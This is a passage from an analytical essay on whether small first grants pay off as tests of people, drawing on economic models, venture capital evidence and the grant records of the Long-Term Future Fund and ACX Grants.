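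Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, concludes that investors were probably responding to the prototypes that Phase 1 paid for rather than to the government's approval. So it was often private investors, not the officials running Phase 2, who acted on the evidence.

A charity can expect a similar pattern when its grantees apply for renewals. In the worked example, 28% of the people with a good signal are exceptional. Suppose employers hire half of the exceptional people and a tenth of the ordinary ones before the charity decides on renewals. Only 18% of the remaining grantees are then exceptional. If employers instead hire 70% of the exceptional people, the share falls to about 11%, and the charity should not give any of the remaining grantees a $200,000 grant on that evidence alone. The first grants would still have been a success, but the charity could not tell that from its renewals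 alone.

Each award a company had already won also reduced the effect of a new one on its patents by about 20%. A funder has less to learn about a company it has supported five times, and such a company may need the money less.

### Renewal as an incentive

The prospect of a renewal also affects how grantees behave during the first grant. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes a simple model by Stephen Maurer and Suzanne Scotchmer, in which a researcher who receives a grant can do the promised work or spend the time on something else. The grant is worth *v* to the researcher, for example in prestige, and the work takes effort that is worth *κ* to avoid. In each later period, the researcher has another idea worth funding with probability *λ*, and they discount the future at a rate *r*.

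Suppose the funder gives further grants only to people who did the work every time. A researcher who takes the money and does nothing gains *v* once. One who does the work gains *v* − *κ* now and the same again whenever they have a new idea. Doing the work is therefore the better choice if

*λ* ≥ *rκ* / (*v* − *κ*)

If a grant is worth 10 to a researcher, the work costs 4 and the discount rate is 10%, the researcher will do the work if they have at least a 7% chance of a good idea per period. If the discount rate is 50%, perhaps because the researcher doubts that the funder will still exist, the chance has to be at least 33%. A funder that cannot credibly offer renewals will therefore get less work and weaker evidence from its first grants.

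In this model, the best policy is to fund every first-time applicant and then keep funding only those who delivered. Productive people keep going, while the others take one grant and drop out. No real funder could do this with thousands of applicants, and the model assumes the funder can see at the end of each grant whether the person worked. It also leaves out researchers who can get their next grant from another funder. The model still shows why a funder should expect to waste some first grants even if its renewal policy works perfectly.

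A strict renewal rule can also make people too cautious. Carnehl and colleagues describe another model, by Gustavo Manso, in which a researcher chooses between a safe project and a risky one. A funder that wants the risky one has to tolerate early failure and reward long-run success. This is compatible with the first model if the funder cuts off people who did not do the work but keeps some whose ideas turned out to be wrong. A six-month report may not show which of these happened, so a funder should ask grantees what they tried and what they ruled out.

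Deadlines can help too. When a project has an early step that the funder cannot check, the first deadline should be flexible and the second firm, according to one of the models in the review. For example, a funder could let a first-time grantee reach the halfway point a few weeks late but keep the end date fixed. Longer grants may do less for newcomers. In a survey of American professors, longer grants encouraged riskier projects only among those with long-term job security, which few first-time grantees have.

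### How investors in start-ups use stages

Venture capital firms have staged their funding for decades because they are not very good at predicting which companies will succeed. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful firm gave companies when the firm first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1. As with MATS's finalists, this shows only that the partners could hardly rank the companies they had already chosen.

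The investors make up for this in later rounds. They give a company enough money to answer one important question, such as whether its technology works, and decide on the next payment once they have the answer. About 55% of the American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and these produced about half of the total gross return.

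Kerr and colleagues also compared companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with others that had started at the same size in the same industry and year. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the other group employed two-thirds of their whole group's starting number. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that investors may simply have picked companies with more room to grow. Still, a group of companies can do well overall even when most of them close.

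The cost of testing an idea affects whom investors will fund. Kerr and colleagues report industry estimates that some internet companies that would once have cost $5 million to set up could now start for under $50,000. Investors responded by backing more young, inexperienced founders, whose prospects they would previously have considered too uncertain. Venture capital firms largely withdrew from fields such as renewable energy, where tests remained expensive because showing that a technology works may require a full-sized plant.

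### Why the remaining years matter

A result is useful only if it arrives before the decision it could change. Someone with a six-month grant that ends in June may need to know by the end of April whether to look for a job. The funder then has only four months of work to judge. A short extension can allow more time for evidence to arrive, and an early project small enough to finish before the decision can provide evidence sooner.

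The value of what a funder learns about a person also depends on how many years of work remain. Take the known researcher and the newcomer again, but suppose the funder can test the newcomer only by employing them in the known researcher's place for a year. The known researcher produces 10 units a year. The newcomer has a one-in-five chance of producing 18 a year and otherwise produces nothing. After the first year, the funder keeps whoever is better.

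| Years remaining | Keep the known researcher | Try the newcomer for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 108 |
| 20 | 200 | 224 |

The trial loses 6.4 units in the first year and gains 1.6 in each later year, so it is worthwhile only if more than five years remain. A two-year trial would require more than ten years, and a six-month trial more than two and a half.

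The same reasoning applies when nobody knows how many years remain. Goel and Goodman's rule of thumb is that planning for *T* periods is like valuing each period's reward at 1 − 1/*T* times the one before. Five years corresponds to a factor of 0.8, at which the trial exactly breaks even. A funder who thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the newcomer's work will stop being useful would therefore be indifferent about the trial.

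In AI safety, a funder that discovers an excellent person may have less time to benefit, because AI systems could take over most of the research within a few years. Suppose this halves the value of everyone's work in the original example, so that an exceptional researcher produces work worth $600,000 and an ordinary one $25,000. Someone with a good signal would then produce work worth $186,000 on average, which is less than the $200,000 that follow-on funding costs, so the first grant would be worthless as a test.

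That calculation may be too pessimistic, because if less time remains, the funder can also pay for fewer years. If the cost of follow-on funding is also halved, the test would be worth $21,500, still more than the first grant's net cost of $15,000. Research done sooner may also be more valuable if it affects how people build the most powerful systems, and AI tools may let a good researcher do more each year. But a funder that expects little time to remain should prefer short tests, and should skip the test for people it is already fairly sure about.

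New philanthropic money would have the opposite effect by making follow-on funding more likely. In the original example, raising the share of good signals that lead to funding from 35% to 70% would double the test's value to about $30,000. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model of start-up investment (*Financing Risk and Innovation*, 2014), investors who expect money to be scarce later choose less innovative companies now. Consistent with this, Kerr and colleagues cite evidence that companies that first received venture capital when money was plentiful failed more often, but reached higher valuations when they succeeded. Grant-makers who expect more follow-on money should likewise accept more long shots, and should not be alarmed if more of them fail.

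More money helps only if somebody has time to look at the results. Biotechnology companies can get their results assessed more easily than most grantees can. A small company can run an experiment that raises a drug's chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, then sell the project to a pharmaceutical firm that employs people to assess such results. Patents protect the small company while it negotiates, and the buyer can check the science for itself.

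A shorter horizon makes reliable follow-up more important. If the value of the work and the cost of follow-on funding both halve, a first grant covers its net cost only if at least about 70% of good signals lead to funding, twice the share needed before.

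## What the records of two small-grant programmes show

With the worked example's original figures, a first grant repays its cost as a test if at least 35% of good signals lead to follow-on funding. Two programmes have published enough about their grantees for a comparison with that figure, though neither tried to measure it. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 to 2026, an average of roughly $42,000 each. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander runs the other programme, ACX Grants, through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The programme supports projects in many fields, from deworming drugs to AI safety, and spent about $3 million in its first two rounds.

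### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants of 2018 and 2019

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviews the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people in the field often publish, then judged whether the grant had met expectations. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

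| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | $35,000 |

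Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants for which there was very little information also did, the figure would be 74%. Those six were larger than the others on average and accounted for 36% of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to count a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up some of these grants, he found that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

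He put the success rate at 30% to 40%, a little lower than his own table suggests. He found it disappointing, but added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The table can't show whether it was, because it compares each grant with what the fund hoped for and leaves out how much the grant achieved. A modest workshop that went to plan counts as much as a project that changed a field. The hopes also came from enthusiasts, since in the April 2019 round the manager most excited about each grant wrote its summary (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

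Sempere published two of his assessments. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. Vyacheslav Matyuhin had received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. He said that the money had kept the centre open until 2020, when it began to support itself, and that it was now running 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, relying mostly on Matyuhin's own account.

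He kept the other assessments private because a bad public review, possibly a mistaken one, could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, and a few found them useful. But unlike the fund, a laboratory thinking of hiring one of the 23 could not learn from these assessments.

His most relevant finding is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seem to have done significantly better. He took this to suggest a model in which people first work for free, show what they can do and get paid later, and he acknowledged that this has drawbacks. The main one is that it excludes people who can't afford to work for free. The finding rests on very few people. Suppose that nine of the 17 grantees with known outcomes had experience, and seven of those nine succeeded, compared with four of the other eight. A gap at least that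 large in favour of experience would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Later evaluations of the fund

Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, evaluated the fund in 2023 and recommended it. It found that the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but that the managers responded slowly and should have recorded more and better reasoning about their grants. It blamed both faults on a large increase in applications.

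Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, says that the researchers could spend only about ten working days on each organisation in that year's round, including planning and correspondence. Longview's fund makes fewer and larger grants than the Long-Term Future Fund, which Townsend says has more room to improve its processes. Townsend couldn't establish which fund did more good with an extra dollar, but judged that money given to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to reach projects that nobody else would have paid for.

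These findings are about how the managers made decisions, so donors can learn little from them about what happened to the grantees. Weak records of reasoning are a particular problem for a fund that wants to learn about people, because a manager who didn't write down why an applicant seemed promising can't later check whether that reason was a good one.

Giving What We Can listed another evaluation of the fund among its next priorities in *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), but the fund closed before it was done. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that the old evaluation doesn't apply to the successor, which has a new team, and that a new evaluation will follow in early 2027.

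### What ACX grantees reported

Alexander chose his first grantees in late 2021 from 656 applications and announced a second group in early 2024. His updates list 40 projects from the first round, including two that an outside donor funded, and 33 from the second.

After one year, he asked the first group to rate their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. He reported on Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that the average was 6.5. Of the 33 ratings he published, 24 were above 5 and five were below. He thought applicants might have been too pessimistic at the start, they might be exaggerating to look good, or things might really have gone better than expected.

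He wrote again to both groups in 2025, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* shows how the early ratings compare with later results. The low ratings proved mostly accurate. A neuroscientist who had given himself 1 found the research harder than expected and returned the money. Four grantees had given themselves 4. Of their projects, a forecasting wiki had gone quiet, a climate campaign in Utah had failed to collect enough signatures, and a service that matches scientists with collaborators was still running. Alexander could find no trace of the start-up that the fourth grantee, a drug-screening team, had said it was planning.

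Higher ratings were a poorer guide to how projects turned out. A group making open-source vaccines had rated its progress 6 and then, in Alexander's view, mostly fizzled out. An organisation advising poor countries on economic growth had also rated its progress 6, and it later reported that its work in Rwanda had contributed to 2,000 formal jobs. The comparison is small and informal, but it suggests that a funder should take a grantee's admission of poor progress more seriously than a claim of good progress.

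The three-year updates also describe people who did well after their projects failed or changed. A statistician who had set out to check the designs of drug trials switched to AI safety and worked for a time at Anthropic. A candidate who lost an election now works at an AI policy think tank. A team whose plan for tutoring software no longer made sense after large language models arrived used what it had learned to start a company that teaches programmers unfamiliar code. Under a project-return model, the original projects would count as partial or complete failures, and what these people did later would not count.

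But the updates don't show that anyone learned of these people's abilities through the grants. The think tank may have hired the candidate without knowing about the grant. The clearest case of a funder learning about a person involves Alexander himself. He gave an exploratory grant to a lobbyist who often commented on his blog, to start an organisation in Australia. That organisation became Good Ancestors, which campaigns on AI safety there, and Alexander has since funded it twice more.

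At least 17 of the 73 entries in the 2025 post record no new update from the grantee, and many grantees said his request for one had gone to their spam folder. He found some grantees through their websites. One who had sent no update was running an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires, but he could find nothing about two others. As with the Long-Term Future Fund, a missing update was poor evidence that a project had failed.

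Alexander thought that lobbying and animal welfare groups had done best, though he warned that lobbyists are good at sounding successful. He was least sure about the science grants. Many had produced papers, but he couldn't tell whether anything useful had changed as a result. That is discouraging for a funder of research, who even after three years may not learn what a first grant was supposed to show.

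He did notice some traits that went with success. The best teams worked extremely fast. The founders of Manifold, a prediction-market site, created about five institutions in the time some grantees took to settle on a business plan. People who wrote their applications well also tended to do well, though most of them applied before AI-written applications became common.

### A rough valuation

To check whether the $3 million had been well spent, Alexander estimated what a venture capital investor would have earned from the same grants. The start-ups that grew out of them were together worth about $50 million. Investors at the earliest stage usually end up with about 5% of a company, and a stake that size would be worth $2.5 million. Only about a fifth of the grants went to would-be start-ups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. The total, $12.5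 million, is about four times the cost.

Alexander called this a sanity check rather than a real number, and it relies on old, unreliable valuations of three companies. Manifold was valued at $22 million but has struggled to find revenue. Highway Pharmaceuticals was valued at $5 million. He describes the third, Valuebase, as worth $14 million in one place and as having raised $14 million in another, which would make it worth considerably more. If Valuebase was worth $14 million, the three companies total $41 million and the estimate falls to about $10 million. Also leaving out Manifold reduces it to less than $5 million.

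The multiplication by five is the weakest step. It assumes that a dollar given to a charity achieved as much as a dollar given to a start-up, which is most of what the calculation was meant to determine. The estimate also doesn't subtract what the founders would have achieved without the grants. Manifold received only $20,000, and Alexander doubted that he could take full credit for everything its founders did later.

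### Who gave the grantees more money

At least eight of the 40 projects in the first group raised more money from others within a year. Legal Impact for Chickens, which sues farms for cruelty, raised $800,000, more than ten times its grant. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave $1.6 million to a group developing the deworming drug oxfendazole, more than the $1.5 million Alexander had raised for the whole first round. Several other projects received much larger grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Alexander wrote that this later funding "may have been the most important result of this grants program", because it was more money than he had moved himself.

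In the worked example, a quarter of grantees give a good signal, so the 35% break-even point is about 9% of all grantees. ACX Grants had eight out of 40, or 20%, apparently more than twice the break-even rate.

That comparison is too favourable, because much of this money arrived before the grants had produced many results for other funders to respond to. One grantee had promised to write forecasting questions. He received much larger grants for other forecasting work and, with Alexander's permission, put the original project aside, so its outcome can't have been the reason for the larger grants. The other funders may have trusted Alexander's choice, or liked the same people for the same reasons. The FTX Future Fund was also looking for new ways to spend a lot of money that year. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, grantees who showed promise had one fewer funder to approach.

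Alexander made his third set of grants in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. The 39 grants it describes range from $5,000 to $150,000, with a median of $45,000, and total about $1.6 million. Three funded the continuation of work he had supported in 2024: $94,000 for a campaign to reward kidney donors, $85,000 for research on African cities and $65,000 for Good Ancestors. All three are well above the median, as one would expect if he were using earlier grants to decide where to make larger ones.

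Sempere received $50,000 in the same round for a team that forecasts disasters. He was also one of Alexander's evaluators, so Alexander arranged for an outside funder to help cover the grant. Funders can easily learn about people informally in fields this small, but it is hard for anyone to give an independent opinion.

### Are unproven applicants underpriced?

Before the first results came in, Alexander argued that a small funder adds most by finding people whom others undervalue. In Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, he wrote that a funder who backs only Harvard PhDs with another funder's approval could be replaced by a simple rule to fund prestigious people. By 2025 he was disappointed to find that people with obvious credentials had usually done better than small, scrappy start-ups. His main example was Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology for animal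 welfare. Its founder had attended Yale and worked at Google, and Open Philanthropy was already supporting it. By contrast, many promising readers of his blog had been about to turn their ideas into organisations but then floundered.

Sempere's finding about experience is consistent with this. Together, these findings are evidence against a simple version of the claim that unproven applicants are undervalued, in which funders overlook many newcomers who would do as well as people with a record. If that were true, the newcomers these two programmes chose should have done about as well as the rest.

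A more careful version of the argument is that a dollar spent on unproven applicants makes more difference, even though they fail more often. Suppose that half of the credentialled grantees succeed and only 20% of the unproven ones. If other funders would have paid for 70% of the credentialled successes and 10% of the unproven ones, 15% of credentialled grantees and 18% of unproven ones succeed only because of the grant. If other funders would have paid for only half of the credentialled successes, the figures are 25% and 18%, and the credentialled grantees are the better choice. Neither programme recorded what other funders would have done. Alexander was puzzled that Innovate Animal Ag seemed to need his money despite being such an obvious choice. Even when another funder would have paid, a grant frees that funder's money for something else, so credentialled applicants look somewhat better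 than this calculation suggests.

Success rates also don't measure how large the successes were. Manifold was one of the scrappy start-ups, and a few more like it could outweigh many respectable results from people with degrees. The two records cover only 23 and 73 grants, so the number of successes that large in each is mostly luck.

The averages don't show whether Alexander accepted too many unproven people, either. A few credentialled applicants who were almost certain to succeed would raise their group's average, even if he had judged every borderline case perfectly. To check his cutoff, he would need to compare applicants just above and just below it. But neither programme has published what became of the people it turned down, including 612 in the 2025 round alone.

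Neither record shows what anyone learned from the failures. When the neuroscientist returned his grant, Alexander learned that the project needed more money than he could realistically provide, and that the man was honest. If another funder later relied on that, the grant was more useful than its result suggests, but the updates wouldn't show it. Gathering such evidence wasn't Alexander's main aim. The experienced grantmakers he consulted advised him to give less weight to the chance that a promising student would become impressive one day, because predicting this required too much foresight. He noted that Tyler Cowen does the opposite at Emergent Ventures and that it works for him. ACX Grants is therefore a better test of choosing projects than of scouting for people.

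### What it costs to run a small-grant programme

Alexander had to compare proposals to screen antibiotics, study gender norms and stop swine fever in Uganda, and people told him to reply within a month or two. He enlisted experts from effective altruist organisations and formed a biology committee of five, including an ex-girlfriend who worked in biotechnology and a woman he had once met at a party.

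The committee members' ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, while his guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. If 0.55 is the average for each pair, the combined ratings of another five such people would correlate with this committee's at about 0.86, so most of the noise in individual ratings cancels out. But experts can agree and still be wrong. On three proposals, one evaluator gave the highest possible rating and another gave the lowest. In one disagreement, one evaluator thought a virus technology looked useful, while another thought it could lead to bioterrorism.

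A good scientific review can still miss things. The committee recommended a project whose science was sound, but a friend who invested in start-ups asked why a well-funded incubator no longer backed the team, and why an impressive executive had disappeared from its reports. Alexander recruited the friend too. By 2025 the programme had evaluators in nine areas, and about 100 more people had offered help that Alexander didn't need.

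Most of this labour was unpaid, so it doesn't appear in the $3 million. A rough estimate for 2025 can use the EA Infrastructure Fund's rate of an hour for every $10,000 granted. At that rate, granting $1.6 million takes about 160 hours, or 15 minutes per application. If a senior evaluator's time is worth $1,000 an hour, that is $160,000. If each of the 654 applicants spent five hours applying and valued their time at $25 an hour, their time was worth another $82,000. The total comes to nearly $6,000 per grant. Subtracting this from the $28,000 gain from a first grant in the worked example would leave $22,000.

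Evaluators with little time look for shortcuts, which can mislead them. Several biology applicants impressed Alexander by naming the same famous Harvard professor as an adviser, until a committee member who worked for the professor explained that the professor found it hard to say no. Other applicants wanted a small grant mainly to tell richer funders that Alexander was on board. If each funder relies on the one before, three approvals may reflect only one real assessment. Applicants with no earlier approval then find it harder to get started.

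Paying people was also difficult. PayPal's fees of 2% to 3% would have taken more than $1,000 from a $50,000 grant, and banks limited the size of transfers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that houses EA Funds, agreed to make the payments. But American law restricts what a charity can support, so Alexander had to handle some grants himself, including those for activism. One grant would have let a researcher take time off to rethink their career. It was hard to justify to the government, but a funder might make that kind of grant to learn about a person. In 2025 Alexander also needed lawyers, some of whom worked for free.

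After his first round, he hoped to invent a new kind of institution so that he would never have to run another round. He has since run two more and expects to begin a fourth in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers faced many of the same problems for longer. On 11 August 2026 they announced they were stepping back, and EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund the same day. Caleb Parikh, who had led the old fund, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

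Other funders were now active in the fund's area, and its managers had other work that felt more useful. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together.

Legal risk was another reason. Parikh wrote that many of the grants he found most exciting also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, such as grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed that he was changing what he would consider funding to suit the charity's needs. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work under it. A programme's accounts therefore understate the burden of legal work on unusual grants, because they leave out the grants that a manager stops considering.

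He also doubted that the field's greatest need was more hours of evaluation. He thought the ability to notice important things that others underrate, and then act on them, was scarcer. In his view, full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work to develop deep views of their own, whereas the old fund had relied on people who did such work and made grants on the side. He added that the small grants did need dedicated staff, because there were so many of them.

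Parikh didn't hand the fund's name to the new team because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. He is probably right, so much of what the managers learned from more than 820 grants will leave with them. Some of it will still be used, because Parikh is advising the new fund and the old managers are to oversee the spending of three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The managers also forwarded applications there when the applicants had agreed, so other donors can now see candidates that only the fund had seen before. Lightcone Commons normally charges 5% for its platform and evaluators, so it is a cheap way to reach several funders at once if its evaluations are good.

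### Are organisations now scarcer than people?

The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million and a full-time head. In the launch post, EA Funds argues that AI safety has many ways of finding and training people, including fellowships, courses and grants to learn new skills, but far fewer ways of starting organisations that could employ them. It expects a great deal of new money from people who have become rich through AI, and doubts that enough organisations exist to spend it well. It says the number of people who try to found one depends partly on the risk, since most would have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. Whether they can run a pilot at all often depends on getting a first $25,000.

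This fits the shortage of entry-level jobs in the field, since a new organisation with ten jobs makes it worthwhile to find ten more good people. The argument would be stronger if the post gave figures on how many good candidates can't find work. EA Funds was also raising money for this purpose when it made the argument.

If EA Funds is right, first grants will still be useful as tests, but funders will need to test for different things. A six-month research grant shows little about whether someone can hire staff, raise money or close a failing project. A pilot can show some of this, but small start-ups were the group that most often disappointed Alexander. A fund that backs many founders should expect similar results, and will need to find out quickly which of them deserve a second grant.

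The new fund has promised quarterly reports, the first by the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge it by them. It plans to include its assessments of the grants' impact and representative explanations of what it funded and why.
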